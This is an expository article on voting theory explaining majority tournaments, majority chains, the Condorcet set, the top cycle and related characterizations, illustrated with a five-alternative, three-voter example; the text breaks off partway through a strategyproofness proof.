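# Slater Orders, the Top Cycle and the Copeland Rule: Transitivity and Weak Majority with an Odd Number of Voters

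## Majority comparisons with an odd number of voters

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into a collective decision. In its standard setting, every voter ranks the same alternatives (candidates, bills, building sites) from best to worst. The most direct way to use these rankings is to compare the alternatives two at a time by majority vote. If the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two alternatives equally, every comparison has a winner. The results can still form a cycle, in which one majority ranks x above y, another ranks y above z, and a third ranks z above x. Because of such cycles, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, pairwise majorities do not always produce a ranking.

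Slater orders, the top cycle and the Copeland rule are three ways to get a usable result when majority comparisons are circular. A Slater order is a strict ranking that goes against as few majorities as possible. The top cycle is associated with a ranking that never goes against a majority but allows ties. The Copeland rule ranks the alternatives by how many others each one beats.

Slater orders, the top cycle and the Copeland rule all start from majority comparisons of pairs, and a theorem published by Kenneth May in 1952 gives a good reason to do so. With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only method that always picks a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and never makes a winner lose because a voter has switched to it. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, give a short proof.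 Suppose x wins under another method with fewer votes than y. Move voters one at a time from y to x until the two totals have changed places. Since x has only gained votes, x must still win. But the new situation is the old one with the names x and y exchanged, so y must win, which is a contradiction. No fully satisfactory counterpart of May's theorem exists for three or more alternatives, and many different rules have been proposed for that case.

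### Margins, parity and tournaments

A *profile* is a list of the voters' rankings, each a strict order of the alternatives. An alternative x *beats* y if more voters rank x above y than y above x, and the *majority relation* holds from x to y exactly when x beats y. The *margin* of x over y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x.

Let n be the number of voters and w the number who rank x above y. Because the rankings are strict, the other n − w voters all rank y above x, so

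$$\text{margin of } x \text{ over } y = w - (n - w) = 2w - n.$$

Grossi (2021) states this identity in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*. Since 2w is always even, the margin is odd whenever n is odd. It therefore cannot be zero, so no pair can tie. With three voters, the winner of a pair leads by 1 or 3; with five, by 1, 3 or 5.

An odd number of voters does not guarantee that there are no ties. If one of three voters is indifferent between x and y, or abstains on that pair, and the other two disagree, the margin is 0. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, therefore assumes an odd number of voters, strict preferences and no abstentions. He argues that exact ties are improbable in large elections and that small committees usually have a tie-breaking rule. That seems a fair simplification, although ties are common enough in small bodies that most of the definitions need a second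 version for them.

A *tournament* is a relation in which, for every two alternatives, exactly one beats the other. The name comes from round-robin contests without draws. An odd number of strict rankings always yields a tournament under majority comparison, because no pair can tie. An even number also yields one when no pair happens to tie, but Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, point out that the same tournament then arises from an odd electorate with one voter fewer. With an even number of voters all margins are even, so if none is zero, every winner leads by at least 2. Removing any one voter changes each margin by only 1 and so leaves every result the same.

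### Five alternatives and three voters

Take five alternatives a, b, c, d, e and three voters, who rank them as follows, best first:

- voter 1: a b c d e
- voter 2: b c d a e
- voter 3: d a b c e

Five alternatives make ten pairs.

| Pair | Result | Voters on the winning side | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a beats b | 1, 3 | 1 |
| a, c | a beats c | 1, 3 | 1 |
| a, d | d beats a | 2, 3 | 1 |
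| a, e | a beats e | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| b, c | b beats c | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| b, d | b beats d | 1, 2 | 1 |
| b, e | b beats e | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| c, d | c beats d | 1, 2 | 1 |
| c, e | c beats e | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| d, e | d beats e | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other one. When one exists, it is the obvious choice for anyone who cares about majorities. This profile has none, because a loses to d, b to a, c to a and b, d to b and c, and e to all the others.

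The profile instead has a *majority cycle*, a sequence of alternatives in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Here a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. The cycle arises even though each voter's ranking is consistent, because a different pair of voters decides each comparison. Voters 1 and 3 put a above b, voters 1 and 2 put b above d, and voters 2 and 3 put d above a. No voter could belong to all three majorities, since that voter would have to rank a above b, b above d and d above a. There is a second cycle of length three, a, c, d, and one of length four, a, b, c, d. Alternative e belongs to no cycle.

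### The three-cycle test

A relation is *transitive* if x over y and y over z always imply x over z. A transitive tournament is already a strict ranking of the alternatives, with the Condorcet winner on top, and a group that has one needs no further rule to produce a collective ranking. To find out whether it has one, it is enough to look at triples: **a tournament is transitive exactly when it contains no cycle of three alternatives.**

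A tournament is transitive exactly when it has no three-cycle. In a transitive tournament, if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z, so the three cannot form a cycle. Conversely, suppose a tournament has no three-cycle, and let x beat y and y beat z. Because a tournament has no ties, either x beats z or z beats x. If z beat x, the three would form a cycle, so x beats z, as transitivity requires. The equivalence can fail when ties are allowed. If x beats y, y beats z, and x ties with z, the three do not form a cycle, but the relation is not transitive.

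Every tournament with a cycle has a three-cycle, so longer cycles need no separate check. Armstrong (2006), in *Tournaments*, proves that a transitive tournament has no cycles by considering a shortest one, and the same method works here. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₖ be a shortest cycle, where each alternative beats the next and xₖ beats x₁. Two alternatives cannot beat each other, so k is at least 3. Suppose k is 4 or more. If x₁ beats x₃, leaving out x₂ gives a shorter cycle. If x₃ beats x₁, then x₁, x₂, x₃ is a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the choice of a shortest cycle, so k is 3. For tournaments, "transitive", "without cycles" and "without three-cycles" therefore mean the same thing. In the example, a beats c, so dropping b from the four-cycle a, b, c, d leaves the three-cycle a, c, d.

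The number of three-cycles follows from the number of wins of each alternative. Every transitive triple has exactly one member that beats the other two, so an alternative with s wins is at the top of s(s − 1)/2 transitive triples. Summing this over all alternatives gives the formula of Kendall and Babington Smith, which *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) restates. Alternatives a, b, c, d and e have 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0 wins, so there are 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 8 transitive triples. Five alternatives form ten triples, and the remaining two are the three-cycles already found. Five alternatives can have at most five three-cycles, so the example is only moderately circular.

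### What takes the place of the majority relation

When the test finds a cycle, any collective ranking has to depart from the majority results somewhere. The ranking may be strict or a *weak order*, a complete transitive ranking that can contain ties. For example, a weak order can place a, b, c and d level, all above e.

A *social preference function* turns a profile into one or more collective rankings. A *voting rule*, which much of the literature calls a "social choice function", turns a profile into a nonempty set of winners. Taking the top alternatives of a collective ranking gives such a set. Plurality counts only first places. In the example, a, b and d have one first place each, while c and e have none. As a social preference function, plurality returns the weak order with a, b and d tied above c and e. As a voting rule, it returns the set {a, b, d}.

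Both definitions allow more than one answer, which is unavoidable for rules that treat voters alike and alternatives alike. Suppose three voters rank three alternatives x y z, y z x and z x y. The majorities form a cycle, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x. Replacing x by y, y by z and z by x throughout gives the same three ballots in a different order, so such a rule cannot pick one alternative as the sole winner. It must return a tie or several rankings.

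### McGarvey's theorem

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that every tournament is the majority relation of some profile, so a rule cannot ignore tournaments with complicated cycles.

The proof builds the profile. Take any tournament, and for each pair in which x is to beat y, add two voters. List the remaining alternatives in any order as z₁, z₂, …, zₖ. One of the two voters has the ranking

x y z₁ z₂ … zₖ

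and the other has the ranking

zₖ … z₂ z₁ x y.

Both voters put x above y. They disagree on every other pair, because one ranks x and y above all the z's, the other ranks them below, and the two list the z's in opposite orders. Together they give x a margin of 2 over y and leave every other margin unchanged. Once every pair has its two voters, each intended winner leads by exactly 2.

For m alternatives, the construction uses m(m − 1) voters, which is an even number. Adding one voter with any ranking makes the number odd. Each margin then goes from 2 to either 1 or 3, so no majority result changes.

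For the example tournament, the construction uses 20 voters plus one extra. For the pair in which d beats a, for instance, it adds one voter with the ranking d a b c e and another with e c b d a. Three voters were enough for this tournament, and the construction usually uses more voters than necessary. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) note in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* that three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven alternatives, though no fixed number is enough for tournaments of all sizes.

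The theorem shows that every tournament can arise from majority voting, but not how often each one does. McGarvey's construction uses pairs of voters with almost opposite rankings, and such an electorate would be unusual. The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking. But a rule designed for unrestricted rankings must give an answer for every tournament, because none can be ruled out in advance. Conversely, as Miller remarks, any problem that comes up in a study of all tournaments can also arise in majority voting.

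### Rules that depend only on who beats whom

Slater orders, the top cycle and the Copeland rule depend only on the majority relation. Peter Fishburn's 1977 classification puts such voting rules in class C1. Rules that also depend on the margins, but on nothing more, belong to C2, and all others belong to C3.

Rules that use only the majority winner of each pair discard much of the information in the ballots, so they need some defence. Horan and Sprumont (2022), in *Two-stage majoritarian choice*, give informational parsimony as a key motivation, because such rules need only one verdict per pair. May's theorem supports each of those verdicts taken singly. Such rules also treat voters equally, because a list of who beats whom doesn't identify the voters. They apply even where there are no voters, as in a table tennis league, or where a panel has judged products two at a time and kept only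 the winners. By McGarvey's theorem, the possible inputs of such a rule are all tournaments, which graph theorists have studied in depth.

Majority comparisons treat a majority of one vote the same as unanimity. In the example, b's 3–0 win over c counts the same as d's 2–1 win over a. With more voters, the margins can differ much more. Suppose 101 voters hold the three rankings of the example, with fewer than half in each group. Any two groups then make a majority, so all ten results stay the same. If 49 voters rank a b c d e, 49 rank b c d a e, and 3 rank d a b c e, then a beats b by only 3 votes, while b beats d by 95. If the last two groups swap sizes, so that 3 voters rank b c d a e and 49 rank d a b c e, then a beats b by 95 and b beats d by 3.

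The Borda rule, which belongs to C2, ranks each alternative by the sum of its margins over all the others. In the electorate with 49 voters for b c d a e, b comes first with a score of 294, against 104 for a. In the electorate with 49 voters for d a b c e, a comes first with 288, against 110 for b. A rule that depends only on who beats whom must produce the same result for both electorates and for the original three voters.

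## Transitivity and weak majority as demands on a collective ranking

A group that wants to replace circular majorities with a ranking would like the ranking to be transitive and to follow every majority, so that x stands strictly above y whenever x beats y. A transitive majority relation meets both demands, but a single cycle makes them incompatible. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, a ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z, against the majority for z over x. Five alternatives have 541 weak orders, 120 of them strict, and in the example the cycle a, b, d rules them all out.

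Cycles arise because three majorities need not have a voter in common. Any two majorities share at least one voter, because each contains more than half the group. That voter accepts both verdicts and is consistent, so majority voting preserves any condition that links only two verdicts. Transitivity excludes a combination of three verdicts (x over y, y over z, z over x), so majority voting can violate it. In *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints*, Endriss (2018) proves a general result for groups that answer several connected yes/no questions by majority, separating the conditions that voters meet from the conditions on the group's answers. The majority's answers are guaranteed to meet the group's conditions exactly when the voters' conditions imply the group's, and every group condition that links three or more answers follows from a voters' condition on at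 most two.

Without the demand for transitivity, the group could keep the majority relation. *Is the preference of the majority representative?* (Bhattacharya and Gravel, 2021) measures the distance between two relations by adding up a positive weight for every comparison on which they differ. With an odd number of voters, the majority relation has a smaller total distance from the voters' preferences than any other relation, because each comparison adds to the total separately and siding with the majority always adds less than siding with the minority. In the example, three voters compare ten pairs each, for 30 comparisons in all. The majority relation matches 25 of them, and every strict ranking matches fewer.

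### Transitivity as a condition on the result

One response to cycles is to limit the rankings that voters may hold. Bowman and Colantoni (1973), in *Majority Rule Under Transitivity Constraints*, left the voters alone and put the restriction on the majority decisions. The idea is easy to write as a set of inequalities. For each pair, let p(x, y) be 1 if the collective ranking puts x above y and 0 if it puts y above x, so that p(x, y) + p(y, x) = 1. Then require, for every three alternatives,

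$$p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) \le 2.$$

This inequality excludes the cycle x, y, z. By the three-cycle test, the solutions in zeros and ones are exactly the strict rankings.

Choosing the best of these solutions is an integer programme, an optimisation whose variables must be whole numbers. Bowman and Colantoni allowed several measures of how well a ranking reflects the majorities, including nonlinear ones. Blin and Whinston (1974), in *A Note on Majority Rule under Transitivity Constraints*, preferred to treat the task as a quadratic assignment problem, another standard type of optimisation. In reply, Bowman and Colantoni (1974), in *Further Comments on Majority Rule Under Transitivity Constraints*, explained both versions by the fact that the measures become linear on whole-number solutions. This is true of a measure that adds up a term for each pair because any function f of a variable p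 that takes only the values 0 and 1 equals f(0) + (f(1) − f(0))p.

The inequalities do not depend on the votes, and all 120 strict rankings satisfy them. The group therefore needs another demand to connect the ranking with the majorities, and this demand has to be weaker than requiring the ranking to follow every majority.

There are three obvious ways to weaken it. First, the group can keep a strict ranking and accept *reversals*, pairs that the ranking orders strictly against the majority. The ranking a b c d e has one reversal, because a stands above d although d beats a. Slater orders are the strict rankings with the fewest reversals. Second, the group can allow ties and refuse reversals, which in the example means placing a, b, c and d level. Third, instead of going pair by pair, it can rank the alternatives by a score such as the number of wins, as the Copeland rule does. In the example,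 this puts a and b level at the top, c and d level below them, and e last. Scores can also produce reversals, and here a again stands above d.

### The weak-majority constraint and its adjacent form

The *weak-majority constraint* requires the collective ranking to put x at least as high as y if x beats y. The ranking may therefore tie x with y, but it may not put y above x.

The constraint forces all the alternatives in a cycle to be level. If x₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats x₃ and so on until xₖ beats x₁, then each alternative must stand at least as high as the next, and xₖ at least as high as x₁. By transitivity, none can stand above another. In the example, a, b, c and d form a cycle, so they must be level. Since all four beat e, either e stands below them or all five are level. A complete tie satisfies the constraint in every profile, so anyone who uses it must also rule out unnecessary ties.

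A strict ranking has no ties, so "at least as high" means "above" and the constraint becomes the full demand again, which no ranking can meet when there is a cycle. The *adjacent form of the constraint* requires only that no alternative stand directly above one that beats it.

The restriction to neighbours excludes the majority reversals that can be corrected without changing any other comparison, and allows the rest. Suppose y stands directly above x although x beats y. Swapping them corrects this pair and changes no other, because every other alternative stands above both or below both. If other alternatives stand between y and x, a swap also affects comparisons with those alternatives. In the ranking a b c d e, where d beats a, exchanging a and d would correct that pair but would put d above b and c, both of which beat d.

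The condition goes back to Young and Levenglick's *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, a 1977 research report published as a journal article in 1978. They call a social preference function "Condorcet" if it satisfies two clauses. If x beats y, the function never returns a ranking with y directly above x. If x and y tie and the function returns a ranking with them adjacent, it also returns that ranking with the two swapped. With an odd number of strict voters, ties cannot occur, so only the first clause, the adjacent form, applies.

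Young and Levenglick used the condition to single out a rule that John Kemeny had proposed. Kemeny's rule returns the rankings that match the most individual comparisons. It satisfies the adjacent form by the swapping argument, since exchanging two neighbours in favour of the majority raises the number of matches by the margin. In the example the rule returns a b c d e, which matches 24 of the 30 comparisons. Young and Levenglick proved that it is the only social preference function that satisfies their condition, treats all alternatives alike and is consistent. Consistency means that if two separate electorates have some collective rankings in common, the rule returns exactly those rankings for the combined electorate. Kemeny's rule depends on margins, so it belongs to Fishburn's class C2. This dependence comes from the consistency requirement, since the adjacent form depends only on who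 beats whom.

Later authors have used other names for the same or closely related conditions, many of them in judgment aggregation, the study of group decisions on logically connected yes/no questions. A ranking fits this framework as a set of answers to questions of the form "is x above y?". Rankings that satisfy the adjacent form appear there as "Condorcet admissible" orderings, as results of the "maximal Condorcet rule" in Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2015), *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, and as results of the "maximal sub-agenda rule" in Lang and Slavkovik (2013), *Judgment Aggregation Rules and Voting Rules*. The names differ because these authors start from different definitions, which have to be proved equivalent. Endriss complains that the field has no consensus on terminology and that many of the names are confusing.

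### Majority chains always exist

With no tied pairs, "y does not beat x" means the same as "x beats y", so a strict ranking satisfies the adjacent form exactly when each alternative beats the next one. Such a ranking is called a *majority chain*, or a Hamiltonian path in graph theory. Its top alternative would win a runoff against the runner-up.

A constraint is useful only if some ranking satisfies it. László Rédei proved in 1934 that every tournament has a Hamiltonian path, and his proof shows how to build one by inserting one alternative at a time. The chain starts with any single alternative. Once it has grown to x₁, x₂, …, xₖ, the next alternative y goes directly above the highest alternative in the chain that y beats.

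- If that alternative is x₁, then y becomes the new top and beats x₁.
- If it is a lower alternative xⱼ, then y beats xⱼ. It does not beat xⱼ₋₁, so xⱼ₋₁ beats y, because there are no ties.
- If y beats nobody in the chain, put it at the bottom. Then xₖ beats y.

In each case every alternative still beats the next, and repeating the step adds them all to the ranking. Inserting the example's alternatives in alphabetical order gives a, then a b, then a b c. Alternative d beats a, so it goes on top, and e beats none of the others, so it goes to the bottom, giving d a b c e. Starting with d and inserting c, b, a and e gives a b c d e instead.

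Rédei also proved that the number of chains is always odd. A transitive tournament has only one, since a chain's neighbouring pairs then determine all the others. The example has five:

a b c d e,  b c d a e,  b d a c e,  c d a b e,  d a b c e.

The list is complete. Since e beats no other alternative, it cannot stand directly above anything and must come last. Among a, b, c and d, the alphabetically earlier alternative wins every comparison except the one between a and d. A chain can therefore go backwards in the alphabet only by stepping from d to a. If it never does, it begins a b c d. If it does, b and c can each stand either before d or after a, which gives four more chains.

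The same count works for any number m of alternatives whose majority relation would be transitive if the last alternative did not beat the first. There are 2^(m−2) + 1 chains. With ten alternatives, reversing this one result among 45 raises the number of chains from 1 to 257.

### The Condorcet set

The adjacent form might still seem too weak, because it compares a ranking only with those obtained by exchanging neighbours. Perhaps a more thorough rearrangement could respect all the majorities that a chain respects and some others as well. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, show that this never happens. They define the *Condorcet set* as the set of rankings whose agreement with the majority cannot be enlarged. A ranking belongs to it if no other ranking agrees with the majority on all the same pairs and on at least one more. Their theorem is that, when no pair ties,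 **the Condorcet set consists of exactly the majority chains.**

The swapping argument gives one half. If a ranking is not a chain, some alternative stands directly above one that beats it, and swapping the two enlarges the ranking's agreement with the majority. For the other half, suppose a ranking agrees with the majority wherever a chain x₁, x₂, …, xₘ does. The chain agrees with the majority on each pair of neighbours, so the ranking must also put x₁ above x₂, x₂ above x₃ and so on to the bottom. By transitivity it is the same ranking as the chain, so no other ranking can enlarge the chain's agreement with the majority.

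"Enlarged" means that pairs are added to the set, not that the set is replaced by one with more pairs. The ranking c d a b e agrees with the majority on seven of the ten pairs and a b c d e on nine, but both belong to the Condorcet set because c d a b e respects d's win over a and a b c d e does not.

Chains can disagree about many pairs. Nehring and colleagues show that all chains rank a pair the same way exactly when the two alternatives do not lie on a common majority cycle. In the example, all five chains put e last but disagree on each of the six pairs among a, b, c and d, even though reversing one pairwise majority would make the majority relation transitive. Nehring and colleagues compare their result with Richard McKelvey's theorem of 1979, which shows that majority voting over policy positions almost always leaves every outcome possible.

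### Deciding one pair at a time

In *sequential majority voting*, a committee considers the pairs of alternatives one at a time in a fixed order. The majority decides each pair unless earlier decisions and transitivity already determine the result. For example, if the committee has ranked d above a and a above b, it does not vote on b and d, because d must rank above b.

The table shows the example worked through twice, once going down the list of pairs and once going up. "Forced" marks results that follow from earlier decisions.

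| Pair | Majority winner | Result going down the list | Result going up the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | a | b (forced) |
| a, c | a | a | c (forced) |
| a, d | d | d | d |
| a, e | a | a | a |
| b, c | b | b | b |
| b, d | b | d (forced) | b |
| b, e | b | b | b |
| c, d | c | d (forced) | c |
| c, e | c | c | c |
| d, e | d | d (forced) | d |

Going down the list produces the ranking d a b c e. Going up produces b c d a e, because the group has already settled c over d and b over d when it reaches d's win over a, so b and c must then rank above a. The voters and their preferences are the same in both cases, but d finishes first going down and third going up.

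Both results are majority chains, and this holds in general. Nehring and colleagues prove that sequential majority voting can produce exactly the rankings in the Condorcet set. Suppose the procedure ended with y directly above x although x beats y. The majority did not decide that pair, so earlier decisions must have forced it through at least one intermediate alternative z, with y above z and z above x. But then y is not directly above x, a contradiction. Conversely, any majority chain results from voting first on its neighbouring pairs from top to bottom. The majority decides each of these pairs in the chain's favour, and transitivity settles the rest.

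The outcome is *path dependent* if it varies with the order of the votes. This happens exactly when the majority relation contains a cycle, since otherwise there is only one chain. Nehring and colleagues interpret the order in two ways. If it is a matter of history, the number of chains measures how much the outcome depends on accident. If a chair chooses it, the chains are the chair's options. Both interpretations assume that voters answer each question sincerely, without trying to influence later ones.

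### A chain that overrules everyone

Nehring and colleagues treat membership in the Condorcet set as necessary and sufficient for a ranking to count as majoritarian. The case for necessity is strong, because if a ranking is not a chain, the group could respect one more majority without giving up any other. It's hard to see why a majoritarian would refuse.

Sufficiency is harder to accept. The ranking c d a b e results from voting on c and d, then d and a, then a and b, then b and e. Voters 1 and 2 prefer c to d, voters 2 and 3 prefer d to a, and voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b. By transitivity, c must then rank above b, even though all three voters prefer b to c.

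*Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) studies this problem using the same majority pattern on four alternatives, which was already known from the voting literature. The problem cannot arise with three alternatives, because an answer can then be forced only by two earlier majority decisions, and any two majorities share a voter. That voter's ranking is transitive, so at least one person supports the forced answer. With four alternatives, it can take three majority decisions to force an answer, and the three majorities need not have a voter in common.

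Two arguments support counting even this ranking as majoritarian. First, a sequence of ordinary majority votes leads to it. Second, Nehring and colleagues show that for every chain, there are positive weights for the pairs under which that chain alone has the greatest weighted agreement with the majority. Giving each neighbouring pair more weight than all the non-neighbouring pairs together is enough. For c d a b e, this means treating the narrow 2–1 result between a and b as more important than the unanimous result between b and c. Someone might have a reason to do that, but it would have to come from outside the ballots.

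Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proposed ranking alternatives by their number of wins and breaking ties by Borda score. In the example this gives b a d c e. This ranking is outside the Condorcet set because it is not a chain, as a beats b and c beats d. Nehring and colleagues conclude that the method is not genuinely majoritarian. Yet b a d c e matches 22 of the 30 individual comparisons, while c d a b e matches only 20. Each ranking reverses three majorities, and those reversed by b a d c e are all 2–1. Swapping a with b and c with d would improve b a d c e, which is a good argument for excluding it but does not make c d a b e any more attractive. Membership in the Condorcet set seems a reasonable requirement, but it does not guarantee a good ranking.

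The group can avoid the problem by first deciding the pairs on which everyone agrees. These decisions cannot conflict with one another, because every voter's ranking contains them all, and no later decision can overturn them. This method requires knowing which majorities are unanimous, whereas Nehring and colleagues, extending work by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, use only the majority relation. An alternative x *covers* y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. When all voters prefer x to y, x covers y, since every voter who ranks y above some z also ranks x above z.

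Covering cannot form a cycle, because an alternative has more wins than any alternative it covers. The group can therefore vote on the covering pairs first and keep all the results. In the example, the covering pairs are b over c and each of a, b, c and d over e, which are the five unanimous pairs. Voting on them first excludes c d a b e, the only chain with c on top, and leaves the other four chains possible.

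## The top cycle: never reversing a majority

Every majority chain in the example reverses at least one majority, whichever pairs the committee votes on first. A group that refuses to reverse any majority therefore has to accept ties, which the weak-majority constraint allows. Exactly one ranking satisfies this constraint with the fewest ties, and its top level is the top cycle.

An alternative x *reaches* y if a path of majority wins leads from x to y. In the example c reaches b, because c beats d, d beats a and a beats b. Every alternative also counts as reaching itself. The *transitive closure* of the majority relation holds from x to y when x reaches y.

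Any ranking that satisfies the constraint must put x at least as high as y whenever x reaches y, since no step of the path goes up. So every such ranking contains the closure. The closure is itself a weak order. It is transitive because a path from x to y followed by a path from y to z leads from x to z, and it is complete because, with an odd number of voters, one member of each pair beats the other. It puts two alternatives level when each reaches the other, and every other ranking that satisfies the constraint must do so too. Since the closure also satisfies the constraint, **the transitive closure is the weak order with the fewest ties among all those that never reverse a majority.**

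The other rankings that satisfy the constraint come from merging neighbouring levels of the closure. With k levels there are 2^(k−1) rankings in all. The example has two levels, {a, b, c, d} and {e}, so it has two rankings, the closure and the complete tie.

If x stands on a higher level of the closure than y, then y does not reach x, so y cannot beat x and x must beat y. Each alternative therefore beats everything on every lower level, and the ranking never puts one alternative strictly above another without a majority in favour. A level has either one member or at least three, because if x beats y and both are on the same level, the path from y back to x must pass through another alternative on that level. Miller lists the stronger property that when all the alternatives in a tournament can reach one another, some cycle passes through each of them exactly once. In the example this is the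 cycle a, b, c, d.

The closure reverses no majority result, but it keeps only four of the ten, the wins over e, and turns the other six into ties. It therefore ranks e last and leaves the other four alternatives tied. If just one result were different and a beat d, the closure would be the strict ranking a b c d e and would keep all ten.

### The smallest set that beats every outsider

A *dominant set* is a nonempty set of alternatives whose members all beat every alternative outside it. The set of all alternatives is trivially dominant, and a Condorcet winner forms a dominant set by itself. Dominant sets are nested, because if neither of two dominant sets contained the other, some x in only the first and some y in only the second would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

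The top cycle is the smallest dominant set. To show that it is dominant, take a member x and an outsider y. If y beat x, then y would reach every alternative through x and would belong to the top cycle, so x beats y. To show that it is the smallest, take any dominant set D. No outsider beats a member of D, so no path leads into D from outside. Members of the top cycle reach every alternative, so they must all lie in D.

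In the example, the dominant sets are {a, b, c, d} and the full set of five alternatives. In general, they are the top level of the closure, the top two levels together, the top three, and so on. We can therefore build the whole ranking by finding top cycles repeatedly. The top cycle is the first level, the top cycle of the remaining alternatives is the second, and so on.

The statistician I. J. Good reached this definition in *A Note on Condorcet Sets* (1971). C. J. Goetz had called any dominant set a "Condorcet set", but an election can have several of these, so Good looked for a condition that would single one out. He first required that every alternative lose to some member of the set, and then also that every member beat another member. More than one dominant set can still meet both requirements. For example, suppose D, E and F form one cycle, D′, E′ and F′ form another, and each of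 the first three beats each of the last three. Then {D, E, F} and the full set of six both qualify. Good finally required that the set be minimal, meaning that no part of it beats all the rest, and proved that exactly one dominant set satisfies this condition.

His proof that such a set exists has a slip. The proof starts with the full set and repeatedly removes an alternative that beats none of the others, assuming that one can be found until the minimal set remains. In the example of the two cycles, the full set is not minimal, but every alternative beats another one, so none can be removed. The theorem is still true, because among finitely many dominant sets one has the fewest members.

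Much of the literature nevertheless calls the top cycle the "Smith set", after the mathematician John H. Smith. His *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973) mainly characterizes point systems, which award points according to positions on the ballots, and studies runoffs. It also introduced a condition that connects it to the top cycle, requiring a ranking to place every member of a dominant set above every alternative outside it. The weak-majority constraint permits merging neighbouring levels of the closure, but Smith's condition forbids this because the levels above any gap together form a dominant set. The closure is the only weak order that satisfies both.

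### Chains, agendas and the top cycle

The top cycle is also the set of alternatives that head a majority chain. One direction is immediate, since the head of a chain reaches every other alternative by going down the chain, and so belongs to the top cycle.

For the converse, suppose x reaches every other alternative, and let x₁, x₂, …, xₖ, with x₁ = x, be a longest path of distinct alternatives starting at x. If the path omits some alternative y, then y beats xₖ, since otherwise we could add y at the end. It also beats xₖ₋₁, since otherwise we could insert y between xₖ₋₁ and xₖ. Repeating the argument up the path shows that y beats every alternative on it. The same holds for every other omitted alternative, so no alternative on the path beats any alternative off it. Then x cannot reach y, which contradicts the choice of x. The longest path therefore contains all the alternatives and is a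 majority chain with x at its head.

The five chains in the example have the heads a, b, b, c and d, so the set of heads is again {a, b, c, d}. Nehring and colleagues take this result as a partial foundation for the top cycle, since the chains make up the Condorcet set.

Chains also connect the top cycle with committee agendas. Suppose a committee puts two alternatives to the vote, sets the winner against a third, and continues until every alternative has had its turn. If voters always support the alternative they prefer, the possible final winners are exactly the members of the top cycle. Nehring and colleagues trace this characterization to Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*. For agendas of this form, the proof is short. Once a member of the top cycle is put to a vote, only another member can defeat it, so the final winner is a member. Every member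 is also at the head of some chain, and it wins if the committee takes the alternatives in order from the bottom of that chain to the top.

With the chain c d a b e, for example, the committee first votes on e and b. Alternative b wins but then loses to a, a loses to d, and d loses to c. A chair who knows the voters' preferences can thus get c elected.

### Consistent choice from different sets of alternatives

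The philosopher Thomas Schwartz came to the top cycle through a dispute about what makes a choice rational. Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no method of forming a collective ranking of three or more alternatives meets a short list of mild conditions. Schwartz (1970), in *On the possibility of rational policy evaluation*, blamed Arrow's condition of collective rationality, which treats a rational choice as the choice of the best available alternative. He drastically weakened that condition and allowed comparisons of the strength of different people's preferences, but the conditions were still inconsistent. He concluded that the idea of maximizing had to be abandoned.

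When majority preferences form a cycle, there may be no Condorcet winner, and so no best alternative for the group to choose. The group can still choose from a set in which no member loses to an alternative outside it. Schwartz developed this idea and gave axioms for it in a 1972 paper. When no pairs are tied, the smallest such set is the top cycle.

The economist Georges Bordes showed in 1976 that this way of choosing has its own kind of consistency. His condition is that if the group's choice from a set of alternatives includes any member of a smaller set within it, the choice must also include everything the group would choose from the smaller set alone. Suppose the group decides every pair by majority and chooses a from all five alternatives. It would choose d from a and d alone, so it must also choose d. It must then choose b and c too, because each beats d. The condition does not require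 it to choose e, which beats none of the other four.

A choice that meets Bordes's condition must include every alternative that beats one of its members. It therefore includes everything that reaches a member, and so the whole top cycle. The top cycle also meets the condition. If x belongs to the top cycle of the smaller set, it reaches every member of that set, and if one of those members reaches everything in the larger set, so does x. The top cycle is thus the smallest choice that meets the condition. Lars Ehlers and Yves Sprumont proved in 2008 that, when no pair ties, two conditions on what happens as the set of alternatives shrinks can replace the requirement of being smallest (Brandt and Lederer 2023, *Characterizing the top cycle via strategyproofness*).

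### A characterization by strategyproofness

Brandt and Lederer's own characterization starts from a different requirement, that no voter should gain by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always elects a single winner, and there are three or more alternatives that can each win, only a dictatorship meets this requirement.

Rules that return sets of winners avoid the theorem, but then one has to say when a voter prefers one set to another. Brandt and Lederer use a comparison that goes back to Peter Fishburn. A voter prefers the set X to the set Y if

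- the voter ranks everything in X but not in Y above everything in Y, and
- the voter ranks everything in X above everything in Y but not in X.

A voter with the ranking a b c prefers {a} to {a, b}, and {a, b} to {b, c}, but does not prefer either of {a, c} and {b} to the other. These preferences make sense if a chair will later choose from the set according to a ranking that the voter does not know. The voter then prefers X to Y if X leads to at least as good a result as Y under every ranking the chair might have, and to a better one under some.

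A rule is *strategyproof* in Fishburn's sense if no voter can, by misreporting, obtain a set that he or she prefers, in this way, to the set that honest voting gives. Plurality is not strategyproof in this sense. Suppose two voters rank a b c, two rank c a b, and one ranks b c a. Plurality returns {a, c}. If the fifth voter reports c b a, it returns {c}, which that voter prefers. Brandt and Lederer note that the same five ballots are also a counterexample for the Borda rule and Kemeny's rule, among many others.

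The top cycle passes the test. Let Y be the top cycle when everyone is honest and X the top cycle after one voter misreports. Suppose this voter prefers X to Y.

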